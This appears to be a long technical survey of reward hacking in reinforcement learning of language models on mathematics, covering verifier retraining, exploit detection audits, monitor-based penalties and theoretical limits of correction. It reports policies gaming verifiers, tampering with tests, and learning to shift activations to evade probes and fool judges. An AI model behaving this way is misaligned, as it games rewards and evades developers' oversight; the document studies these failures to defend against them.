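| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, never updated | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| *Cooper* | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed verifier, Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed near step 120 while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated verifier, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. *Cooper* reports a 16% relative decrease for Qwen with the fixed verifier, but average accuracy fell from 54.9% to 38.9%, which is 16 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. The drop may have been larger, because the five benchmark scores listed for that run average 29.2%.

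This is good evidence that updating the verifier prevented a collapse in these runs, but weaker evidence that it improves on rules, since each model gained only 0.5 points. Qwen's gain fell to 0.4 points when the researchers converted the scores into rewards of 0 and 1. The runs were also short. If the batch size of 512 refers to problems, ten passes through the data take about 195 steps, so the updated verifier was tested for only about 75 steps past the point where the fixed one failed.

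VerifyRM's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not make it worse at judging ordinary answers. But the test doesn't show whether VerifyRM became harder to exploit, because its accuracy was almost the same when training began, and the version that the policy exploited started from the same point.

*Cooper* trains its verifier, VerifyRM, on negative examples made by corrupting the endings of correct solutions, not on false positives collected from the policy. These examples may teach VerifyRM to compare the final answer with the reference more carefully, which could make many exploits less effective, including some that nobody has found. Or frequent updates may keep changing what the verifier accepts, so that no exploit earns rewards for long enough to spread. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

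The method has two gaps that harvested examples could fill. First, all its positive examples are responses that Math-Verify accepts, so VerifyRM is never trained on correct answers that rules can't recognize, which were 37% of correct answers in the test set described above. Second, *Cooper* skips the update when Math-Verify accepts none of the 16 responses to a problem, because there is no accepted response to rewrite. If an exploit spread to nearly every response, the verifier would get almost no updates just when it needed correcting.

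### Training on the exploits themselves

Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning a judge on outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented collapse in the one policy-judge pairing tested, but the retrained judge still wrongly accepted some newly found outputs. Retraining on these errors can therefore work within a run, but the result doesn't show what happens when a policy trains for longer or starts again.

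An experiment outside mathematics tests this more directly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to act as a clinical counselor. Its reward came from a model of psychologists' preferences. The policy learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as opening with "Okay" and stacking several questions in one reply. The reward kept rising while the score on a separate counseling benchmark fell.

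The researchers then retrained the reward model on these habits. For each prompt, they paired a response that showed none of the known habits with a response that showed at least one. The response without the habits also had to be in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores. These pairs added about 15,000 to the original 30,000. Accuracy on the test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

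The benchmark score of a policy trained against the new reward model again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Examples aimed at known exploits had increased the reward model's training data by half, but the policy learned mostly different exploits.

This result may overstate the danger for mathematics. A preference model has no reference answer, and many features of a reply can affect its score, so there are many ways to exploit it. A mathematics verifier that only compares a short extracted answer with the reference has a narrower task. The experiment also covered only one round of retraining in one setting, and its preferred responses were ones the original reward model had scored highly, which may have preserved some of that model's biases. Still, it shows why testing a retrained model only on old exploits is not enough.

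Baldo and colleagues had more success with a method that doesn't change the reward model. During the training run, a language model writes descriptions of undesirable behaviors, a second model checks every response for them, and each one found subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Late in training, the counseling policy scored 3.84 on the benchmark with these penalties and 3.39 without them. Each description takes effect as soon as it is ready, without restarting the run, but the method can penalize only behaviors that have already appeared.

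For mathematics, the equivalent is to add a rule before the model-based check, such as requiring that the answer parse as mathematics. Retraining is more useful for false positives that rules can't describe, such as a formula that looks equivalent to the reference but differs in one term.

### Repeated rounds and forgetting

If each repair reveals new exploits, the developer has to repeat the loop without undoing earlier repairs. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, each time collecting preferences between two new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They compared training the reward model on the latest data, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on everything collected so far. Training on everything worked best, and the fixed-size sample was only slightly better than the latest data alone.

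Keeping all the data makes each round of training take more compute than the last. If every round adds the same amount, the fourth uses four times as much data as the first. Over four rounds, the reward model processes ten units of data instead of the four needed to train on each new set alone. For a small verifier, the extra training probably takes little compute compared with generating the policy's responses, and labelling may cost more than either.

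The reward model became more reliable over the rounds, but most of the improvement came in the first three, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The policy and reward models were much smaller than those now used for mathematics, and the policy was never trained against a mathematical verifier. The results are therefore stronger evidence for keeping old examples than for any particular number of retraining rounds.

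In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used repeated rounds on a much larger scale to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. In each round, they trained the verifier first, then initialized the proof writer from its weights. The improved writer produced harder proofs, which became training data for the next verifier. Experts scored the first proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.

Later rounds relied increasingly on automatic labels. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and further model calls checked whether the problems it reported were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds, the automatic process replaced human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert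 judgment in quality checks.

This process reduces errors that vary from one analysis to another, but it could reinforce systematic ones. If every analysis misses the error in a certain kind of false proof, that proof is labeled 1 and becomes a positive example for the next verifier. Human experts who graded the finished model's competition proofs found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the policy had learned real mathematics from the rewards. The results don't show how much the retraining contributed, or how often each version of the verifier accepted a false proof.

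### Training the verifier alongside the policy

Some recipes update the verifier throughout training, without waiting for an exploit to appear. The main argument for this is that responses become less and less like those a fixed verifier was trained on. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, lost accuracy during reinforcement learning when researchers did not update it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a recipe called PRIME updates such a model by training it on whether each response reached a correct final answer.

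*RL Tango* (2025) trains both the policy and the verifier with reinforcement learning. The verifier first trains alone for 40 steps, and then the policy takes three training steps for each one the verifier takes. The verifier judges each step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. It receives a reward when that verdict agrees with the rule-based check, plus a smaller reward for following the required format.

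Initially, the verifier in *RL Tango* quickly learned to call everything wrong. If the policy solves 10% of problems, a verifier that does this is right 90% of the time. *RL Tango* fixed the problem by weighting each class in inverse proportion to the square root of its size, so with 10% correct responses, each correct response counts three times as much as a wrong one. A verifier retrained mostly on harvested exploits could also learn to reject everything, which is another reason to add correct answers to the retraining set.

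After 200 steps, the policy trained with *RL Tango* averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. This doesn't show that joint training resists exploitation, because the rules still decided the reward for the final answer, while the verifier added rewards for individual steps. The weight of these step rewards decayed from 10% to 0.1%, partly to limit reward hacking. The verifier also learned its verdicts from the rules, including their false negatives, so it would be a poor replacement for the second check in a hybrid.

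In a separate test on a simple word puzzle, *RL Tango* froze the verifier while the policy continued to train. The policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up performing worse than one trained with ordinary GRPO. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so the test shows that misleading feedback does harm, but not necessarily that continual updates help.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, faced a similar imbalance when updating a reward model on mathematics responses. Easy problems produced mostly correct responses and hard problems mostly wrong ones. They weighted each correct response by the share of responses to the same problem that were wrong, and each wrong response by the share that were correct. If nine out of ten responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.1 and the wrong one gets 0.9, so both classes have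 the same total weight. A problem with only correct or only wrong responses gets no weight. If applied to harvested exploits, this rule would ignore a problem on which every response was an exploit, much as *Cooper* does.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) updates the verifier without correctness labels. It adds a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's responses, and rewards the policy for resembling the demonstrations. In a coding puzzle where the policy could tamper with its own tests, tampering increased around step 30 and then quickly fell back to near zero, even though 10% of the demonstrations included it.

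According to the paper, once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the response, and gave it less reward. This works without anyone identifying the exploit, but only if the exploit is more common in the policy's responses than in the demonstrations. The discriminator could also discourage correct answers that people would write differently. *Right in the Right Way* says the method discourages hacking but doesn't claim that it will always prevent it.

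Joint training can also hide a failure if the policy and verifier adapt to each other's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two may settle into a less visible form of reward hacking, in which their agreement looks like success. The verifier's labels therefore need some connection to a source that neither model controls. Updating the verifier more often does not replace that source, because Moya and colleagues found limits on what training data alone can reveal.

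## How can a newly learned exploit be detected during training?

Fuzzing of the kind Ray describes won't find every weakness in a verifier before training, so the developer also has to compare the verifier with something more reliable during the run.

### Scoring the same responses twice

The main test is to score a sample of responses with both the verifier in use and the oracle, and check whether the gap between the two rewards widens. Huang and colleagues found the divergence near iteration 450 this way. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, generated responses and had GPT-4o score them.

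Both checks should score the same responses, because this removes most of the sampling noise. Suppose each check accepts about half of 1,000 responses. If they score separate samples, the standard error of the gap between their acceptance rates is about 0.022. If they score the same sample and disagree on 4% of the responses, the standard error is about 0.006, so the test can detect a change less than a third as large.

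The change in the gap matters more than its level. Here are invented results for 1,000 responses at three points in a run:

| Step | Oracle reward | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Training reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.420 | 5 | 45 | 0.380 | −0.040 |
| 200 | 0.420 | 45 | 45 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.420 | 205 | 45 | 0.580 | +0.160 |

At step 200 the gap is zero only because the new false positives cancel the old false negatives. Developers should therefore log false positives and false negatives separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies judges that score responses against written criteria, similarly compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects.

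Accuracy on held-out problems changes later. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, exploitation took hold only on hard problems, where most responses were wrong anyway. If a policy solves 60% of problems and starts using an exploit on a quarter of the rest, the training reward rises by 10 points and accuracy stays at 60%. Accuracy falls only when the policy starts using the exploit on problems it would otherwise solve. Even then, an accuracy of 60% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a small drop is easy to miss. If the developer grades the held-out problems with the faulty verifier, measured accuracy may rise.

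### Two experiments with stricter checks

Two experiments outside mathematics measured the gap unusually well as it appeared. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the listed trains the right labels, so a policy could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

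To catch this, Helff and colleagues tested the same response on an equivalent puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works, because red cars are still red, but a list of names fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps on the original check. The rewards on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until around step 250, when the renamed-puzzle reward leveled off while the training reward kept climbing. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In a second run rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. An alarm set to detect a drop in true performance would have missed the exploit in the first run, because performance stalled but never fell.

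Renaming only partly works for mathematics. If the answer is a formula in n, the developer can change n to k in the problem, the reference and the response, but a numeric answer has nothing to rename. For numeric answers, it may be more useful to reverse the test and have the verifier score each accepted response again with a deliberately wrong reference, which a legitimate response should fail. If the correct reference is −2 and the wrong one is 2, an answer of −2 fails the second time, but "2 or −2" passes both times under an any-match rule. A meaningless string that a model-based verifier wrongly accepts may also pass with any reference. The test needs one extra verifier call per accepted response and no oracle. It would miss an off-by-one answer that passes because of a loose tolerance, and a model-based verifier might solve the problem itself and ignore the reference. Neither Helff and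 colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tried this test.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) went further and scored every rollout with an exact verifier. The task concerns gates, which are programs that allow or block a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's authorization level. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain each decision by citing the features behind it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

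One of the faulty verifiers rewarded an explanation if the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite almost everything, much as a policy hedges when extra candidates carry no penalty. After 150 steps, the faulty verifier gave it 0.940 on 96 held-out cases, while its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Two policies trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. Training on the faulty verifier produced a true score about 0.22 lower than exact training in the original runs, but only 0.02 to 0.10 lower in ten runs on a second implementation.

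These experiments also confirm that the level of the gap is a poor guide. A verifier that worked from an outdated gate, with one rule missing, scored responses 0.31 too low during training, yet the policy reached 0.875. GRPO uses only score differences within a group, so a verifier that scores everything too low does little harm if it still ranks responses correctly. A verifier that misread each feature 15% of the time scored responses only 0.15 too low, but its policy ended at 0.678, below its starting point.

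### Cheaper warning signs

Oracle calls take compute, so a developer can track simpler statistics at every step and use the oracle more heavily when one of them changes. Each has innocent explanations:

| Warning sign | What it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in training reward | A response that passes on almost any problem | The policy has learned the answer format, or the batch was easy |
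| Shorter responses | The policy has stopped working through problems | The policy has become more concise |
| More final-answer markers per response | Hedging across several boxes | More self-correction, or more problems with several parts |
| The same final string on many problems | A string that fools the verifier | Small integers are common answers |
| More disagreement between two verifiers | Answers that fool only one of them | More correct answers in unusual notation |

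Response length is one of the weaker signs of a newly learned exploit. In Arunkumar and colleagues' two exploited runs, explanations shrank from 65 words to 57 and from 68 to 58, but they shrank even more under the exact verifier, from 65 to 54 and from 67 to 50. The number of cited features separated the runs much better, rising to 7.5 and 8.6 in the exploited runs and falling to just under 4 under the exact verifier. This statistic worked because it counted what the faulty verifier ignored. For a mathematics verifier that might accept hedges, the equivalent is the number of candidate values in the final answer, including each value when one box contains several.

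Repeated strings are easy to interpret if the developer knows how often each string occurs among the reference answers. If 3% of accepted responses end in "2" and 3% of the references are 2, that frequency is normal. If 3% end in a lone brace, which no reference contains, the verifier is accepting invalid answers.

A jump in reward may come too late to be useful. *What Broke & Why* describes agent training in which the number of turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before the reward collapsed, and suggests acting when such a measure exceeds roughly 1.5 times its baseline. Neither number is likely to transfer to mathematics, but a developer needs to log these statistics from the first step to have a baseline from before the trouble started. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

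Five signs that each misfire on 1% of steps will produce about 25 false alarms in 500 steps. A sign that is easy to compute should therefore trigger an audit, and the decision to stop the run should depend on the audit's result.

### How many responses to check

The auditor needs to check only accepted responses to find false positives. If a share f of them are wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing one, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f), or roughly 3/f.

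| Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Responses to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A clean audit of 299 responses therefore suggests that the share is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If the auditor overlooks a fifth of the wrong answers, the same conclusion requires 373 responses. The formula also assumes that the responses are independent. Rollouts to the same problem often share the same error, so auditing one accepted response from each of 299 problems is better than auditing eight from each of 38.

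An audit that can detect an exploit only once it makes up 1% of accepted responses may be too small for a large run. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per iteration. If the verifier accepts half of them and 0.1% of those use an exploit, the exploit is rewarded about four times per iteration. At that rate, it would take almost 60 iterations to reach 234 rewards, the smallest number that preceded a takeover in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. At 1%, it would take about six. Each reward has less influence in a larger batch, so a takeover in such a run may require more rewards, but the short time left at 1% is a reason to start looking well before an exploit reaches that level.

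Checking nearly 3,000 responses by hand every few dozen iterations is impractical, but a second verifier can reduce the number of checks. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 accepted responses are wrong, and that a second verifier rejects 200, including eight of the wrong ones. Since 4% of those 200 are wrong, checking about 74 of them gives a 95% chance of finding an error. Checking only the rejected responses would miss the other two errors, which both verifiers accept, so part of every audit should still be a random sample.

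Grouping the responses by the form of their final answer also helps. One simple way is to replace every number in the answer with a placeholder and group the identical results. If the 10,000 responses fall into 40 forms, reading three of each takes 120 checks and will expose an exploit that has its own form, however rare it is. Grouping helps little with wrong integers, because they have the same form as correct ones.

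*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that groups the actions of coding agents by kind, then directs a reviewer to the kinds that are much more common in one set of logs than in another. In three collections of logs, the first confirmed misbehavior came up after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 under random sampling, so the tool reduced the number of actions to review by a factor of 6 to 23.

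The comparison between sets of logs mattered most in the second collection. When Zhong and colleagues left it out but still favored common kinds of action, they found the first case in that collection after 62 actions on average instead of 4. Results for the other two collections barely changed. When they spread the sample over different kinds of action regardless of how common each was, they took longer on average to find the first case than with random sampling in all three collections. In a training run, an earlier checkpoint can serve as the comparison, so the auditor should start with the forms of answer that have increased most in frequency since then. A very rare exploit may still be too scattered to stand out. Zhong and colleagues also studied agents' tool calls, which are more varied than short mathematical answers.

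### Penalizing or removing flagged responses

A developer can have a monitor automatically penalize each suspicious response or remove it from the update, instead of stopping the run. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these interventions on programming problems with a loophole that let the policy bypass the tests. They trained Qwen3-4B with ten random seeds per setting. The monitor was either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, or a large language model acting as a judge.

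Without a monitor, all ten runs ended up exploiting the loophole. With a simple penalty from either monitor, most runs still did. Artificial monitors that made only random errors did as well as those two or better, even at 70% accuracy, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its success.

The expected rewards help explain this. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged response loses 3. If a monitor errs at random on a share e of responses and the policy honestly solves a share p of problems, the average rewards are

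exploiting: 0.5 + 3e

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3e

Exploiting therefore earns more than honest work when e is more than half of p. In the example that Wong and colleagues give, p is 35% and e is 10%, so exploiting earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25. On problems that the policy solves only 5% of the time, the monitor would have to be wrong less than 2.5% of the time for honest work to earn more. This condition can't be the only thing that matters, because the artificial monitor with 70% accuracy fails it and still compared well with the real ones. But a real monitor's errors follow patterns, so training can push the policy toward a version of the exploit for which e is close to 1.

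Penalties and removal create different incentives to find such a version. Consider a group with two exploits that the verifier accepts and six ordinary wrong answers, where the monitor flags only one of the exploits:

| Treatment of the flagged exploit | Advantage of missed exploit | Advantage of flagged exploit | Advantage of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Remove it from the group | +2.45 | None | −0.41 |
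| Subtract 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Subtract 2 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

Removing flagged responses from training does not discourage the flagged exploit, and it increases the advantage of the exploit that the monitor missed. Penalizing them discourages the flagged exploit, but it also gives the policy a direct comparison between an exploit that the monitor catches and one that it misses.

In the experiments, a policy penalized by a probe first produced exploits that the probe had never been able to recognize, and later shifted its own activations so that the probe stopped working. Removing the flagged responses prevented that shift completely, although some runs still used exploits that the probe couldn't recognize from the start. With the judge, removing responses worked no better than penalizing them. Weak penalties didn't stop the exploitation. Strong ones suppressed more of it, but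 in the most extreme setting 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect responses.

More capable judges also helped, losing less accuracy during training even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Policies trained with the strongest judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the standard judge. Adding easier problems reduced the share of unmonitored runs that exploited the loophole from 100% to 60%, and delayed the exploit by about 70 steps on average. But Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully prevented exploitation without somewhat reducing performance.

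In mathematics, a developer who trusts a monitor enough to penalize the responses it flags could usually build the same check into the verifier. A monitor that affects the reward also becomes less useful for detecting exploits, because the policy learns to avoid detection. At least one check should therefore have no influence on training.

### After an alarm

Once an audit confirms an exploit, the developer should pause the updates and save the current checkpoint and recent rollouts. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving a checkpoint as soon as a warning appears, so that the developer can return the run to a point before the collapse. This only works if the developer has also kept earlier checkpoints.

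The developer then has to find the first affected checkpoint. If the exploit has a recognizable form, a text search of the saved rollouts shows how common it was at each step. Otherwise, the developer has to audit checkpoints. If the exploit only became more common over time, a binary search finds the first affected checkpoint among 40 in about six audits. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) instead inspects a new checkpoint each time the reward has risen by at least 0.05. This puts more inspections where the reward climbs quickly, but it could miss an exploit that spreads while the reward is flat.

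The step at which an exploit begins depends partly on how its start is defined. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a language model judge so that they could calculate how much undeserved reward each response received. They defined the start as the first step at which two smoothed measures, the reward gap and the share of high-scoring responses that used the shortcut, had both passed their thresholds. Twelve reasonable pairs of thresholds gave starting points within 20 steps of each other in four of the six exploited runs, but in one run they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

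Wang and colleagues then had a language model agent look for the starting point in the training logs, without access to the unbiased reward. The agent compared early and late checkpoints, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was and narrowed the range of possible starting points. The best version found the exploit in all six runs. Its estimated starting point was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the other. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison does not measure the false-alarm rate.

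Before resuming training, the developer patches the verifier and uses it to re-score the saved rollouts. The patched verifier should reject the exploit and still accept the correct answers that the old one accepted. The new scores also give a corrected reward curve, which shows how much of the earlier progress was real. The developer also has to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint, because policies that continued training from an exploited state did not recover in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

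The developer should return to a checkpoint from before the exploit became visible, because by then early rewards had already made the exploit more likely. The optimizer's state should come from the same point, since its current running averages still include the later updates. The developer should also discard any stored rollouts with old rewards.

In an experiment similar to this procedure, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three exploited runs, then repeated those runs from the start with the probe as a monitor. The policy did not exploit the loophole again in any of them, and its activations did not shift to evade the probe. In seven runs with new seeds, which changed the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed the exploit, but the policy learned to evade the probe. Resuming with the original data order therefore fairly tests whether a patch blocks the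 known exploit, but gives only weak evidence about whether the policy will find another.

### How far the oracle can be trusted

Some of an oracle's mistakes are harmless. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant, which can't create or hide a growing gap. But the bias may change as the policy's responses change. If a new exploit also fools the oracle, the oracle becomes more lenient at the same time as the verifier.

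Suppose an exploit spreads to 10% of responses, replaces ordinary wrong answers and always passes the verifier. With a perfect oracle, the gap between the verifier's pass rate and the oracle's widens by 0.10. If the exploit also passes the oracle 90% of the time, the gap widens by only 0.01, which an audit of 1,000 responses could easily miss.

Agreement with people on ordinary answers doesn't rule this out. In Huang and colleagues' check, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human judgments very closely, with a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which GPT-4o accepted single symbols and generic opening phrases 14.6% of the time on average. That would reduce the 0.10 in the example to about 0.085, so GPT-4o could still reveal an exploit of this kind. In the same study, Qwen2.5-72B accepted such answers 66.8% of the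 time, though it had accepted only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' deceptive answers, so a model that resists one set of probes can fail badly on another.

Keeping the oracle out of training gives only limited protection. Wong and colleagues took responses from three runs in which the policy had learned to evade one judge, and gave them to three judges not used in training. The training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. Gupta and Joshi also describe policies trained on creative writing and similar tasks whose outputs fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. Using several judges adds less protection than their number suggests. In another study they cite, nine leading models made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

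Mathematics offers a better option, because a program can check some answers almost perfectly. A developer training with a model-based verifier can include problems with integer answers and check the verifier's verdicts on them against an exact integer comparison, as Lyu and colleagues did. If the policy began fooling the verifier with a brace or a paragraph of gibberish, the two checks would disagree immediately. This method would miss an exploit that the policy uses only on formulas or sets, so people still need to read a sample of those answers.

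These oracles can't detect a wrong reference answer if they all compare responses with that same reference. The verifier and the oracle will then give the same wrong verdict, and the gap will stay at zero. To catch such errors, someone has to solve a sample of the problems again without looking at the stored answers, starting with those where the policy often repeats an answer that differs from the reference.

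## Do hardened verifiers last over long runs and against stronger models?

A patched verifier blocks the exploits that its developer knows about. The run then continues, and the developer may later use the same verifier to train a stronger model or add new kinds of problems. Each of these changes affects false positives and false negatives differently:

| Change | Effect on false positives | Effect on false negatives |
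|---|---|---|
| More training steps | The policy has more chances to produce a rare exploit and collect rewards for it | Format rejections become rarer as the policy adapts, but answers that the verifier can't parse still fail |
| A more capable policy | Fewer answers are wrong, but the wrong ones may be more convincing | Rules reject more answers, because harder problems have more complicated answers |
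| A wider range of problems | New answer types need new parsing code, which may have new errors, but new problems may also reject an old exploit | Rejections rise on answer types that the verifier handles badly |

A verifier's false negative rate can rise sharply as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of correct responses on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. That verifier had no reference answers, so difficulty should have less effect on one that compares answers with a reference.

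### What more training steps do

Suppose a policy produces an exploit once in a million responses. A run of 500 steps with 16 responses per step generates 8,000 responses and has less than a 1% chance of containing the exploit. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses per iteration, so the exploit would appear four or five times in 550 iterations. That is far fewer than the 234 rewards that preceded a takeover in Lyu and colleagues' main runs, but each reward makes the next occurrence a little more likely.

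Moya and colleagues analyse what happens once the policy is producing accepted errors. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and they simplify training to gradient flow, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q). Gradient flow never lowers p, but the share of correct responses falls whenever

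p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

For example, if p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the reward goes up by 10 points and the share of correct responses falls from 48% to 45.5%.

Two effects determine whether q grows. Accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so they are reinforced more as they become more common. The update that separates correct answers from rejected ones can also raise the probability of accepted errors more than that of correct answers, or the reverse, depending on which responses resemble each other.

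In simulations with a simple policy, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness first improved and then declined, so a short test would have made the verifier look safe.

### What reward feedback cannot correct

Suppose a verifier accepts both A and B as answers to a problem, but only one is right. The training record, including the policy's responses, the verdicts and the gradients, is the same whichever is right. Moya and colleagues use this argument to prove that no monitor restricted to the record can reliably tell whether a verifier accepts wrong answers, or guarantee the right label for an accepted answer. The same limit applies to correcting the update. Making B less likely reduces errors if A is right, but reduces correct answers if B is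 right, so no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. This includes regularization, which relies only on the policy and the verifier's rewards.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible answer key. Some monitors may still work, because knowledge of the task can exclude some answer keys. For example, a developer who knows that the answer is a number can be sure that a lone brace is wrong. A format rule adds this kind of knowledge.

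Where no rule can settle the matter, someone has to check some of the accepted responses. Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, uses the resulting labels to change the update:

update = reward gradient − λ × P(gradient of the probability of audited errors)

Here λ sets the strength of the correction, and P removes its component along the reward gradient. The correction then leaves the current growth rate of p unchanged, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. Without P, the correction can also suppress correct answers that share features with the errors, as it did at first in the simulations.

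Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B. The task was to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, exploiting and rejected responses, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, with five seeds.

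With ordinary GRPO, the verifier ended up accepting 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when an auditor labeled every accepted response, and 95.2% when it labeled a random quarter of them.

The effect is very large, but the conditions were favorable. The labels were exact, the runs were short, and the policy was already using the one exploit the audits had to catch. The formal guarantee requires the audits to cover every accepted error the policy produces, so a new exploit outside their coverage could still spread. If training keeps favoring errors, the guarantee limits their share but doesn't reduce it to zero.

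Auditing also requires many labels. In a run the size of Huang and colleagues', auditing a quarter of the accepted responses could take about 1,000 labels per iteration, and only an automatic check could supply that many. A developer with a check reliable enough for this could also use it directly as the verifier on some steps, as Egashira and colleagues did.

### When many problems accept the same wrong answer

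A verifier bug can affect one problem or thousands. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much this difference matters, using a tiny transformer policy with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The possible responses were the 100 strings from "00" to "99", so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every response at every step.

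On each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong string. The versions ranged from a different wrong string for every problem to the same one for all 64. The false-positive rate was 1 in 99 in every version, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them all equally.

Before reinforcement learning, the wrong string accounted for about 13% of the probability that the policy assigned to accepted responses, averaged over the problems. The table shows the change in this share during training, in percentage points, averaged over ten seeds.

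| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong string | All problems share one wrong string |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

The first two rows use the Adam optimizer. The +2.8 is not clearly different from zero, because the wrong string's final share ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. At that learning rate, sharing the string mostly removed the suppression. At the next higher rate, sharing strongly amplified the string in all ten runs. At still higher rates, even the separate strings became more common. Whether wrong strings become more or less common therefore depends on the learning rate, but at every rate where training converged, a widely shared string ended with a larger share than separate ones.

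The reason is that all 64 problems update the same parameters. When the policy answers "97" on a problem that accepts it, the update can make "97" more likely on other problems too, and a rejection can make it less likely on all of them. Let V be the average reward and u the share of problems that accept the string. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an accepted "97" has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has −V. If the policy is equally likely to write "97" on every problem, the average push is

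u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

The string becomes more common when the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's pass rate. If the verifier accepts it on half of the problems, it spreads while the pass rate is 30% and declines once the pass rate reaches 70%. An exploit can therefore spread early in a run and fade later.

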